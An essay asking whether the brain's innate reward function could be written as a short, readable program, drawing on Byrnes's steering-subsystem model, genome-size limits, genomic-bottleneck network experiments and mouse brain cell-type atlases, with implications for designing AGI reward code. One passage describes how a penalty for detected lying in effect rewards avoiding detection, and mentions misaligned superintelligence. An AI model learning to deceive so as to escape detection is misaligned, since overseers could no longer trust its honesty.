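# Is the Brain's Reward Function Short and Readable?

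## The claim that innate drives would fit in a short program

Animals have some motivations they never had to learn. A newborn mammal avoids pain and seeks warmth and milk, and it develops a sex drive at puberty. Neuroscientists call these motivations innate drives or primary rewards. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) describe the whole set as the brain's reward function. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to score higher. The reward function is the rule that computes the score from the agent's situation.

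A few of these researchers believe the brain's reward function is compact. They suggest it would take about a thousand lines of code, or a few thousand, while an adult's knowledge and tastes occupy something like 100 trillion synapses. They also expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, to have the same structure, with a large system that learns and a small piece of code that scores it. Engineers could then write their own reward code, which they could read and edit, instead of using evolution's.

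### Reward and learned value

Take a hungry rat in a cage where sugar water drips in one corner. Suppose the rat's genome sets up a single rule: if energy stores are low and the tongue detects sugar, the reward is 1, and otherwise it is 0. That rule is a reward function with one innate drive in it, and it contains nothing about corners. On the first day the rat finds the sugar by accident, and a learning algorithm raises its estimate of how good the corner is. A simple version of the update is

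V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is the current estimate for the corner, r is the reward that has just arrived, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5 and V starting from zero, the estimate climbs to 0.5 after one visit, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. Soon the rat heads for the corner whenever it is hungry. Its liking for the corner is a learned value. If someone moves the bottle, the reward function stays exactly as it was, and the learned value drains away over the next few visits.

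The term in brackets, r − V, is the gap between the reward and the prediction. Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, notes in an essay for the magazine Asterisk that the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel this gap. This finding is a large part of why people describe brains in terms of reinforcement learning.

Reward and learned value can also conflict. In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives the example of an addictive drug. Taking the drug would produce reward, but many people refuse to try it because they do not want to become addicts. They act on the negative learned value of the plan, so someone who had read only their reward function would wrongly predict that they would take the drug. Some alcoholics even take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking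 unpleasant, which amounts to editing their own reward function.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

The picture of the brain behind the short-program claim comes mostly from Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem consists of the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, which make up more than 90% of the brain's volume. In his account, these parts begin with the equivalent of random settings, so their output is useless at first and improves with experience. The steering subsystem is the rest of the brain, chiefly the brainstem and the hypothalamus (a structure of about four cubic centimetres at the base of the brain). The genome wires this subsystem more or less directly. It runs reflexes, controls hormones, and sends out the rewards and other training signals that shape what the learning subsystem learns.

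On this view, two species with much the same sort of cortex can turn out very differently because their steering subsystems reward different things. Marblestone suggests that beavers might get a reward for picking up sticks. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls reward functions "a tiny part of the source code, with a massive influence". He gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. With the signs swapped, the same program would gradually become superhuman at losing, which is really a different game.

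Not everyone accepts the division. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes says he expects most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, to deny that the cortex learns from scratch. He counts on his side modellers such as Randall O'Reilly, who build brain simulations out of simple learning networks. The dispute matters for length because, if the genome also installs ready-made knowledge or preferences in the cortex, even a complete listing of the hypothalamus and brainstem would miss part of what is innate.

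Byrnes describes the contents of the steering subsystem as "business logic", a term from commercial programming for the part of a program that carries out particular real-world requirements. Tax software, for example, might have one rule that attaches an extra form for California and Texas, and another that applies only above half a million dollars. Somebody has to write each of these rules individually because no general principle generates them. Byrnes thinks the genome holds rules of the same sort. In his made-up example, the rules for an animal close to starvation are to reduce its sex drive, raise its pain tolerance, make it feel hungry, and increase the reward for eating. Only the last of these is explicitly about reward, though a lower sex drive presumably also works by changing what the animal finds rewarding.

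Animals could not learn all of these rules from experience. Some have benefits that appear only over generations. Others prevent fatal mistakes, and a mouse that had to learn about hawks by trial and error would die before it learned to avoid them. Reinforcement learning also needs a source of reward before it can begin.

A short reward function appeals to people working on AI safety because it might let them control what an AGI wants. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to have a "reward function slot" in its source code, where programmers can put whatever they want, though he adds that no one knows what to put there. Programmers could instead inspect what the system has learned, but he is pessimistic about that. The learned model might have millions of unlabelled entries, it would keep changing as the system ran, and a firm that kept stopping to check it would lose ground to one that did not.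 A few thousand lines of fixed code look far easier to audit. The post *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* proposes a reward that is a sum of components, each meaningful to the programmer, partly so that people could change an AGI's motivations at the press of a button. All of these benefits depend on AGI being brain-like. If large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, turn out to be enough for AGI, then by Marblestone's own account Byrnes's model has little relevance to AI safety.

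### The published estimates

Byrnes has given the most specific figure. He guesses, with low confidence, that a fairly complete description of the human hypothalamus in pseudocode (program text written for human readers) would take a few thousand lines, and certainly not millions. He offered the number after working through the known inputs and outputs of one group of hypothalamic neurons that drives eating, and after noting that some 25,000 genes have to specify the whole body. He estimates that there are many dozens of such groups, perhaps hundreds. He has read a great deal of the literature, but nobody has written the program out.

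The guess also covers more than the reward function. The hypothalamus starts fevers, makes the kidneys save water and controls the release of stress hormones, and the pseudocode would have to include all of that. But the estimate leaves out the brainstem, which Byrnes thinks has its own business logic, geared more towards detecting things and moving muscles, such as working out whether a snake is in view or which muscles to contract in vomiting. Including the hypothalamus's other jobs makes the number too big as a measure of the reward function, while omitting the brainstem makes it too small, and it is unclear which matters more. Byrnes has separately put the innate reward circuitry at maybe thousands of lines, against millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants, so he evidently does not expect the corrections to change the order of magnitude.

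The figure of a thousand lines comes from Dwarkesh Patel, the host of the podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Patel was puzzling over how a genome could hold enough information to build an intelligent brain, and his answer was that evolution had found good reward functions, which take up little room. He suggested that each reward would take a single line of Python code, and that the genome would need only "a thousand lines like this". He was thinking aloud, and nothing in the conversation supports a thousand over five hundred or twenty thousand.

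Marblestone, his guest, agreed with the general idea but made the program sound much larger. He said the code would have to cover spiders, friends, one's mother, mating, social groups and joint eye contact. He mentioned "a lot of Python code" and "thousands of really weird cells" in the steering regions, with perhaps one type for flinching at spiders and another for being about to taste salt. Patel then objected to his own suggestion, saying that the whole thing seems complicated if the steering subsystem has a separate visual system and the spider rule and the love rule both have to plug into it. "It's still complicated," Marblestone replied. When Patel asked how many bases of DNA the job takes, Marblestone said he didn't know.

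Quintin Pope and Alex Turner start from simpler innate reward circuitry, which they call crude. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises their theory. It was published by CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Turner was a postdoc. In their account, when a friend smiles, the circuitry fires and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to go and see the friend. Repetition leaves a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in the right context, and human values consist of such shards. Pope and Turner don't quantify the circuitry's complexity and hardly need to, because their argument only requires that most of the complexity of human values comes from learning. Byrnes agrees with much of this but would not call the circuitry crude. He thinks it is intricate, though far less so than the desires that grow out of it.

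*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint from February 2026, describes the same structures in nearly the opposite tone. It calls the steering subsystem a "high-dimensional" reward function, full of contingencies and edge cases that "must be enumerated individually". One of its examples is swallowing, in which a brainstem circuit has to activate dozens of head muscles in the right order while accounting for breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach. Swallowing is one of hundreds of such routines. According to the preprint, understanding the system will mean characterising thousands of unique cell types.

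A reward function can be high-dimensional and still fit in "a few thousand lines", because a rule with a thousand separate conditions can be written as a thousand-line program. Whether that counts as short depends on the comparison, since it is far shorter than a description of an adult's learned preferences would be but far longer than AlphaZero's reward of plus or minus one.

The statements are also not independent estimates of the same quantity. The preprint's two authors thank Byrnes for inspiring the subsystem concept and Marblestone for conversations. Marblestone uses a framework he credits to Byrnes, and Patel was responding to Marblestone. Their agreement shows that the idea has spread, but not that the number is right.

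A line of pseudocode can stand for very different amounts of code. Marblestone's sample rule is roughly that if the superior colliculus (a mostly innate visual centre in the midbrain) detects something skittering, and the skin has goosebumps, the spider reflex is triggered. That takes one line as long as something else already recognises skittering. Anyone counting lines has to decide whether the skittering detector belongs to the program or to the machine that runs it, and that decision could change the total a lot. Computer scientists deal with this problem by fixing the interpreter before asking for the description length, the size of the shortest program that does the job, but none of these estimates fixes an interpreter.

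### Short, legible, separable

The claim that "the brain's reward function is short and readable, and engineers could swap it out" raises three questions: how short the smallest complete specification is, whether a competent reader could use it to predict which situations will bring reward and how much, and whether it would still work if detached from everything the brain has learned. Even if the specification is short, it may not be readable or separable from what the brain has learned.

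A reward function can be short and still mislead its reader. Byrnes asks people to compare "negative reward for lying" with "negative reward for getting caught lying". The first seems like a good idea and the second a terrible one, but they describe the same code, because the penalty can only follow lies that something detects. Someone auditing that line would probably approve it and be wrong about what it rewards. Shortness isn't a sign of safety either. In the comments on *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes writes that "a quite simple reward function" would be enough for a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one far more capable than people and today's AI, with aims its makers didn't intend.

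A program can also be long but readable. Tax software can be very long, yet an accountant can still check any given rule. If the steering subsystem is a long list of special cases, it might be readable in the same way, one rule at a time. The difficulty would come from interactions between rules. The preprint describes many opposing drives that keep one another in check, so to know what a hungry, frightened animal will find rewarding, a reader needs to know which drive prevails as well as what each rule says.

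Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, is more pessimistic about legibility. In a comment on *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, a post about how salt-deprived rats come to want salt, he wrote that evolution had left the animals with complicated machinery running on "millions of humanly illegible neural activations". He was describing the rat's working brain, which a short genetic recipe could still produce. But his objection has some force, because the machinery that computes the reward moment by moment might be unreadable even if the recipe is readable.

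A reward function can be separable without being short or readable. Many developers of language models train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and use its scores to adjust the main model. They can replace the reward model with another, but it is very large and nobody can read it.

A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises its own version thousands of times. Marblestone reports that its dopamine neurons fire according to how close each note comes to the memorised one, and that the same circuits suppress the error signals when it sings to a mate. The innate rule, to match the tutor's song except when courting, would fit in a sentence and is easy to understand. But the reward for a particular note also depends on the song the bird memorised, so the rule alone does not determine it.

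Ordinary changes in the steering subsystem are less of a problem. Puberty, body fat and social dominance all alter the strength of innate drives, according to the preprint, which likens this to updating variables in business logic. Byrnes similarly compares such changes to a line of code that adds one to a counter. To predict the reward, a reader would need only the code and the current values of these variables.

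Byrnes thinks that human rewards often depend on what a person has learned, which is much harder to look up. For example, someone who realizes an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment gets the reward at that moment, without seeing or hearing anything new. He explains this by proposing that learned circuits, which he calls thought assessors, predict innate signals and feed their predictions back into the reward calculation. If he is right, the genome's part of the code could be short and clear, but an engineer who copied it exactly would still not know what it rewards in a given adult without knowing what that adult had learned.

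## What the size of the genome allows

Animals inherit their innate drives, and nearly everything they inherit comes as DNA. The size of the human genome therefore sets a rough upper limit on how much a specification of a person's drives could contain. Patel reasoned this way to arrive at a thousand lines, and Byrnes used the number of genes to check his own guess. The limit is much higher than either man's figure.

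DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases. Picking one out of four takes two bits, and the human genome has about 3.1 billion bases, so its capacity is

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 megabytes

Patel put the genome's size at 3 gigabytes, which is roughly the size of the file if each letter is stored as one byte. People carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies are nearly identical, so the second adds little information.

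Much of this DNA seems to do nothing useful. To estimate how much of it matters, geneticists look for constrained places, meaning those that have changed unusually little over millions of years. Mutations in important places tend to leave their carriers with fewer descendants, so they rarely spread. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, compared pairs of mammals and looked for stretches with unusually few insertions and deletions. They estimated that 7.1% to 9.2% of the genome, or 220 to 286 million bases, is constrained. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, reports that a later project, Zoonomia, compared the genomes of 240 mammal species and found a minimum of 11.6%, or 332 million bases. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*,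 used genetic variation among living people to infer that mutations are harmful in about 7% to 9% of the noncoding genome, the part that does not spell out proteins.

At two bits per base, the middle of the 2014 range comes to 63 megabytes and the Zoonomia figure to 83. Some geneticists define function much more broadly. The ENCODE consortium ran biochemical tests across the genome, and about 80% of it showed activity in at least one test. Rands and colleagues object that this definition makes the answer depend on which experiments are run. The 80% figure would give an even looser limit of about 620 megabytes.

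Three thousand lines of code, at 40 characters a line and one byte a character, take up 120 kilobytes. The constrained part of the genome could hold that text 500 to 700 times over. It also has to encode how to build the whole body. Marblestone told Patel that much of the genome goes towards "having a cell at all", and that people share many genes with yeast. But even if the innate drives took up only one percent of the constrained DNA, they would have 630 kilobytes, enough for nearly 16,000 lines.

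The same calculation in reverse converts 63 megabytes into about 1.6 million lines for the entire body. That gives some support to Byrnes's view that the hypothalamus would not take millions of lines, but it doesn't favor three thousand lines over fifty thousand. The genome's size sets only an upper limit, and nobody has measured how much less the drives need.

Comparing species doesn't safely lower the ceiling, even for drives that mice and people share, such as hunger and thirst. Rands and colleagues found that only 2.2% of the human genome, about 17 megabytes, has stayed constrained in both species since they diverged. But the same study estimates that evolution has gained or lost half of today's constrained noncoding DNA within roughly the last 130 million years. Hunger could presumably persist after the DNA that first produced it was lost, if other stretches took over the same function,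 so the DNA behind a shared drive may not all lie within those 17 megabytes.

Total genome size is an even worse guide. The marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human (Zador 2019, *A critique of pure learning*), but its drives are probably not 40 times as complicated.

### Wiring a brain from a few rules

The genome is too small to list the brain's connections. Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, gives the calculation. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with over a thousand synapses each, so it has at least 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying where one connection goes means picking one neuron out of 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. The full list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *Lost in translation* cites a more lenient count of one bit per synapse, but even that total is more than ten thousand times what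 the genome can hold.

Very small animals are an exception. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which neuron connects to which takes 302 × 302 bits, or about 90,000. Its genome holds up to 200 million bits, so in principle its DNA could list every connection.

Larger animals have to inherit rules for wiring instead, a constraint Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. But simple rules tend to produce repetitive networks, and many animals are born with specific abilities. Spiders can hunt from birth, and deer mice dig the style of burrow typical of their species even when foster mothers from another species raise them. It isn't obvious that a compact set of rules could produce such specific abilities.

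Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested the idea with two artificial neural networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). The large network stands for the brain and does a task such as reading handwritten digits. The small network stands for the genome and only generates the large network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron influences another.

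In the digit experiment, every neuron in the large network has a ten-bit label. The small network takes in the labels of two neurons, twenty bits in all, and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair fills in the whole network. The labels are roughly analogous to the surface molecules that help real neurons find their partners. N neurons need labels of only about log₂N bits, so the small network can stay small while the large one grows.

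Training alternates between the two networks:

1. The researchers give the large network random weights and train it briefly on the task.
2. They train the small network to reproduce the resulting weights. It can only approximate them, because it has far fewer numbers to work with.
3. They put the approximate weights into the large network and go back to training it on the task.

For the digits they went round this loop 500 times. What they wanted was a large network that performs well on freshly generated weights, before any training of its own. Formally, they were looking for a genome G that makes

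J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

as small as possible. E₀ is the error rate before any learning, H is the amount of information in the genome, and γ sets how heavily a longer genome counts against the result. In practice they fixed the size of the small network and minimised the error.

| Task | Size of large network | Compression | Performance before training | Performance after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
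| Handwritten digits | 636,010 parameters | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 parameters | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| Photographs in ten categories | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |
| BeamRider, a video game | about 3.3 million | about 3,500-fold | close to the trained score | – |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated runner | – | 4.9-fold | close to the trained score | – |

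Random guessing would get 10% right on either the digits or the photographs. Shuffling the generated weights of the digit reader reduced its accuracy to chance, so its performance depended on how the weights were arranged and not just on their overall spread.

These ratios are impressive, but even the best is far below the 600,000-fold gap in Zador's calculation. The benefit was also narrower than the researchers had hoped. A genome trained on digits did not help a network learn to recognise clothes, and if anything slowed it slightly. Networks with generated weights started better but learned no faster than others. The training method is also unrealistic, as Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge, because it copies what the large network has learned back into the genome, which evolution can't do directly.

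The main difficulty for the short-program claim is that none of these experiments compressed a reward function. In BeamRider, the reward is the game's score, which comes from outside both networks, and the small network stored skill at the game. This matters for Patel's argument because it shows that a small genome could be enough without storing reward functions, if it stored compact wiring rules that produce skills directly. We can't infer from the genome's size how evolution divided the space between reward functions and wiring rules.

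The experiments also show that a description can be short without being readable. The small network behind the 94% result has 1,973 parameters. Printed out, they would take up much less room than 3,000 lines of code, but a reader probably couldn't tell from them which strokes make a seven.

The HalfCheetah task rewards a simulated animal for moving forward quickly. When the animal started from random weights, it often learned to tumble on its head or slide along on its back, which scored about as well as running. It ran normally when it started from generated weights. The reward was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the initial wiring. If brains work at all like this, an engineer who copied the brain's reward code but left out its innate wiring might get quite different behaviour.

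In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) applied the method to networks that need memory. One task was to read a stream of ones and zeros and report whether the last N digits contained an odd number of ones. Their network is a chain of identical modules, each with 20 to 80 neurons, and they added a module each time N increased. They could copy the wiring inside a module, but they used a small network with three layers of 16 units to generate the wiring between modules. This small network took the index numbers of two neurons and of the module as input, and output the weight of the connection between the neurons.

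Two modules of 80 neurons have 6,400 possible connections between them. When the researchers trained these connections directly, the number of parameters grew in proportion to N and to the square of the module size. When the small network generated the connections, the number hardly grew with N. The generated wiring was also much more regular. Two to six underlying patterns were enough to reconstruct the connections of the first 30 modules to 90% accuracy, while the directly trained wiring needed more than 25. Among networks with small modules, those with generated wiring were also less affected by random disturbances to their weights.

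But the memory task is very regular, since each module does much the same thing as the one before. The "business logic" that Byrnes expects in the steering subsystem is highly irregular, so high compression on repetitive tasks is weak evidence about how far those rules would compress. It is better evidence about the cortex, where Zador suspects that evolution has repeated one basic circuit many times.

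### Why counting genes gives too low a limit

Another version of the argument uses the number of genes instead of the number of bases. Humans have some 20,000 to 25,000 genes, which seems to leave little room for a long list of specialised neurons. But genes work in combination. A cell's type depends largely on which transcription factors are active in it. These are proteins that attach to DNA and turn particular genes up or down. If each of k factors can be on or off, there are 2ᵏ possible combinations, so ten factors could distinguish 1,024 cell types and twenty could distinguish about a million.

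*Transcription factor codes patterning neuronal groundplans of the cerebrum* (Elkahlah, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a code of this kind in the fruit fly cerebrum. This region regulates mating, feeding and aggression, as the hypothalamus does in vertebrates. Its neurons belong to roughly 200 families, each descended from a single stem cell. Combinations of transcription factors distinguish the families and give their neurons their general shape. A separate set of factors distinguishes neurons within a family by birth order.

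Using one set of factors for family and another for birth order saves a lot of genes. If every family had ten birth-order groups, the fly could specify 2,000 types with only enough factors to tell apart 200 families and ten groups. Elkahlah and colleagues also found that related neurons can perform the same computation in the circuits for different drives. This is like a function that several parts of a program call. Sharing the function makes the program shorter, but editing it to change one drive may change the others as well.

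Byrnes argued about gene counts online with a commenter called halvorz, who has a background in virology. Byrnes started from 25,000 genes and subtracted a large share because the same genes also have to build the rest of the body. He then added some back because evolution can often adjust several features of one gene separately. He estimated that this leaves room for perhaps a few thousand types of neuron, each with its own job.

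Byrnes wrote that thirty on-off switches set at random would give a billion "cell types", but he could see no reason for the genome to do this. Even if it did, a scientist would have to understand only the thirty switches, not a billion separate types. halvorz replied that something similar does happen. Neurons carry varying mixtures of certain surface proteins, probably so that each can tell its own branches from those of other cells and avoid connecting to itself. halvorz added that a simulation could probably leave out these mixtures and just tell neurons not to connect to themselves, and Byrnes agreed.

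Byrnes argued mainly from side effects. A mutation might usefully make one kind of neuron in the cerebellum more active but also upset the striatum and the auditory cortex. Further mutations can correct those problems, and others can correct the problems that the corrections cause, but only if the genome has at least as many independent features to adjust as there are requirements to meet. A genome with only a few thousand adjustable features could not tune a million cell types one by one. halvorz answered that this limits how easily a species can evolve new functions more than it limits how a brain works once it exists, and added that virologists expect a typical protein to do many jobs.

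Byrnes's condition seems sound to me as a piece of counting, but the number of genes is the wrong number to put into it.

Evolution can also adjust the stretches of DNA where transcription factors attach, and there are far more of those. Ponting reports that the Zoonomia team examined 15.6 million such sites and found that 88% were not conserved, which suggests that most do little. The other 12% still come to nearly 1.9 million, or about 75 for every gene. Byrnes conceded that he could not confidently rule out tens of thousands of neuron types from the genome alone. He called the genome's size a "sanity check" on estimates from counting cells.

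### Kurzweil, Myers and the problem of the interpreter

In 2010 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated that the design of the whole brain, not just its drives, would fit in a million lines of code. Gizmodo reported that he started with the genome's roughly 800 million bytes, which he thought could be compressed to 50 million because the genome is so repetitive. He assigned half of that to the brain and converted the resulting 25 million bytes into a million lines. He added that a simulated brain would do nothing useful until it was trained.

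The biologist PZ Myers called this "awfully bad logic" in a post now on Freethought Blogs. He objected that the genome does not contain a design for the brain, which takes shape as cells and proteins interact during development. Nobody can read the outcome off the DNA sequence. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) concluded that the two men agreed on this point but still disagreed about how much the genome's size reveals about the brain's complexity.

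Kurzweil was right that inherited information is limited and that a brain's learned knowledge has to come from elsewhere. His estimate of 50 million bytes is fairly close to the 63 to 83 megabytes of constrained DNA, although he calculated it differently. Myers was right to object to Kurzweil's last step, which converts 25 million bytes into a million lines of code at 25 characters a line. That step treats DNA as the text of a program, but a computer can't run DNA because only a living cell can use it.

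Computer scientists have a precise way of stating the problem. Let K_U(x) be the description length of x when U is the interpreter. If V is a general-purpose interpreter, such as Python, then

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c

where c is the length of a program that makes V imitate U. Between two ordinary programming languages, c is usually small enough to ignore. For the genome, U is a fertilised egg developing inside its mother, and c is the length of a Python program that simulates the process. Nobody knows how long that program would be.

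In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) explain how much this interpreter contributes by comparing the genome to the middle of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. The list can be short because the second half of the network, the decoder, has already learned how to turn such numbers into a picture of, say, a horse. Without the decoder, the list isn't enough to recover the picture. In their analogy, evolution does the compressing and the embryo's cells do the decoding. The embryo also builds new decoders as it develops, because each new type of cell contains different proteins and so responds to different parts of the same DNA.

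DNA does not have to describe how a protein folds or how a sheet of cells bends, because physics and chemistry make these things happen under the right conditions. Mitchell and Cheney think this makes "blueprint" a misleading word for the genome, because no part of the DNA corresponds to a particular part of the body the way a line on a blueprint corresponds to a wall. They have reservations about "program" too, since it suggests explicit instructions that run in order.

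A few pieces of DNA look like code. The bacterium *E. coli* turns on certain genes only when lactose is present and glucose is absent, which a programmer could write as a single condition. But Mitchell and Cheney regard this as unusual. Most genes are not simply on or off, their activity is noisy, and the same regulatory proteins do different things in different parts of the embryo. A reader probably could not pick out any stretch of DNA as the rule for hunger. Even so, breeders can often change one trait without shifting the average of the others, so traits can be partly separable without each having its own stretch of DNA.

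The difference between interpreters could make a Python version of the drives either shorter or longer than the DNA behind them. It could be shorter because DNA has to specify how to build a neuron, including the surface proteins that halvorz described, while a program only has to state what the neuron does. It could be longer because a programmer would have to write out things that a body gets from its chemistry, such as a hormone spreading through the blood and affecting many circuits at once, so even 1.6 million lines is not a strict upper limit on a readable program.

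In principle, the genome, the simulator, and a description of the egg and its surroundings together set a strict upper limit on the length of the reward function's description. But a programmer who had all of these would still not know what the animal finds rewarding. They would have to run the simulation until the animal had grown, then study its brain much as neuroscientists study real ones.

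## What counts of brain cell types show

Since 2023, neuroscientists have published atlases of the mouse brain that sort millions of cells into types by the genes each cell uses. The hypothalamus and brainstem, the core of Byrnes's steering subsystem, contain many more types than the cortex. Marblestone takes this as some evidence that reward functions account for much of the detail that evolved in the brain. If he is right, the number of types might also give some idea of how long the reward program is.

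### How researchers make a cell atlas

Nearly every cell in a mouse carries the same genes but uses only some of them. To use a gene, a cell first copies it into RNA, so the RNA inside a cell reveals which genes are active. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, worked roughly as follows:

1. They cut mouse brains into small pieces, separated the cells and sequenced the RNA of about 7 million of them, one cell at a time. That is about 5% of the number in a mouse brain. About 4 million of the readings were good enough to keep.
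2. Their software put cells with similar gene activity into the same cluster. A neuron with plenty of RNA from the gene *Agrp* and none from *Pomc*, for example, lands in a different cluster from a neuron with the opposite pattern.
3. Separating the cells loses their exact positions. The team therefore sliced another mouse brain thinly, measured 500 genes in each of 4.3 million cells without moving them, and matched each cell to the cluster it most resembled.

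They ended up with 5,322 clusters, of which 5,205 are neurons. The clusters nest inside 1,201 larger groups, which nest inside 338 subclasses and finally 34 classes. The neurons divide by region like this:

| Neurons in the mouse atlas | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and related areas | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the cortex, striatum and neighbouring areas | 1,051 |
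| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and habenula | 148 |
| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 1,404 |
| Excitatory, dopamine and serotonin neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 1,040 |

The rows add up to more than 5,205 because close to 400 clusters belong to both the striatal and the hypothalamic groups.

The last three rows total 3,875 clusters, more than seven times the 517 in the top row. This exaggerates the difference, because the cortex also has inhibitory neurons and the striatum also learns. If the top two rows are both counted as learning regions, the steering regions have between 2.2 and 3.3 times as many clusters, depending on how the shared clusters are assigned. This range is still rough, because the bottom row includes some neurons of the cerebellum and the hypothalamic row includes part of the amygdala,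 both of which Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem.

Yao and colleagues sequenced far more cells from the cortex and related areas, but still found fewer types there than in the hypothalamus, midbrain or hindbrain. The difference therefore doesn't come from searching the deep regions more thoroughly.

A second team, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), got a similar result in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* by sequencing RNA from 4.4 million cell nuclei instead of whole cells. Their software kept splitting groups of nuclei until it could no longer find at least three marker genes to tell the parts apart. This produced 4,998 clusters, 97% of them made up of neurons. Diversity was highest in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and then the two parts of the hindbrain. The team could assign a location to only 1,937 of the clusters.

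The human brain is much harder to survey. The New York Times (2023) reported on a large human atlas published in 21 papers. Ed Lein of the Allen Institute, who led five of the studies, called it a first draft because the teams had sampled only a tiny fraction of the brain's estimated 170 billion cells. In *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*, Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues (2025) combined 433,369 cell nuclei from eleven donors and found 452 clusters, 413 of them neuronal.

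Of the 413 human cell clusters, 131 had no counterpart in an earlier mouse atlas. Some of the mismatch arises because the two datasets cover slightly different tissue. But in a central part of the hypothalamus that both cover well, 30 of 91 human clusters still had no match. A programmer who copied the mouse's drives would therefore probably get a fair amount wrong about human drives.

### Copying circuits and adding types

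In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, who were also senior authors of the Langlieb atlas, propose an explanation for the difference between regions. They argue that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum run general-purpose learning algorithms, which gain capacity when evolution adds more copies of the same circuit. The human lineage's cortex doubled in size compared with the chimpanzee's in only 6 million years, which is easier to explain if it grew by adding copies rather than new designs. A second copy of the thirst circuit would do little except provide a backup in case of injury. The hypothalamus or brainstem needs a new circuit to handle a new problem, and in their view a new circuit needs new types of neuron.

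Chen and Macosko describe both patterns as power laws. If a region has N neurons and T types, then

T = aNᵇ

where a is a constant and the exponent b is below 1 for learning regions and above 1 for steering regions. To take made-up exponents, doubling the neurons in a learning region with b = 0.2 would add about 15% more types. Doubling them in a steering region with b = 1.2 would add about 130%.

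Yao and colleagues found that a single area of cortex contains more cell types than many individual subregions of the hypothalamus or brainstem do. The cortex's total is still fairly low because its areas mostly share the same types, while those subregions tend to have their own.

The evidence for the power laws is weaker. Chen and Macosko compare regions within one species, the mouse. They can show that steering regions with more neurons have more types, but not that a region gains types whenever it grows larger over evolution. The human hypothalamus provides a rough check. It is several times the size of an entire mouse brain, so we might expect thousands of types under a steep power law. Tadross and colleagues found 413 neuron clusters, against 320 in the mouse atlas they used for comparison. Their data included fewer human neurons than mouse neurons, and they may have missed rare types,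 so the result neither supports nor refutes the scaling law.

Patel asked Marblestone why each reward would need its own cell type. Marblestone answered that neurons in a learning network can start out with a fairly repetitive pattern of connections, and experience then strengthens the useful ones. But a reflex that has to work the first time can't get its connections this way. Suppose neurons that detect skittering have to connect to neurons that trigger a flinch, and not to neighbouring neurons that respond to salt. If all the cells had identical surfaces, a growing nerve fibre couldn't tell the flinch neurons from the salt neurons by touch. Marblestone thinks the most likely solution is that cells carry different surface proteins, and a synapse forms when two matching cells meet. Cells with different proteins use different genes, so they appear in an atlas as different types.

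He acknowledged that there could be other ways to wire neurons without learning, such as relying partly on their position or the order in which they grow.

Yao and colleagues tested how well they could identify a cell's subclass from a limited set of its genes. With 534 genes for adhesion molecules, which help cells attach to one another, they were right 81% of the time. They were right 75% of the time with 534 genes picked at random from those that differ between clusters, and 94% with 534 transcription factor genes. Types therefore differ in their surface molecules, as Marblestone's explanation requires, but those molecules identify a type only slightly better than a random selection of marker genes. However, all the mice were adults, and some of the labels that guide wiring in a young brain may have switched off by then.

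Even if every innate circuit needs distinct cell types, the number of types could be quite different from the number of reward rules. One rule may use several types, such as one to detect goosebumps, another to combine that signal with the sight of something skittering, and another to set off the flinch. Rules can also share types. Ten types of detector and ten types of output neuron can form a hundred pairings, so twenty types could be enough for a hundred rules.

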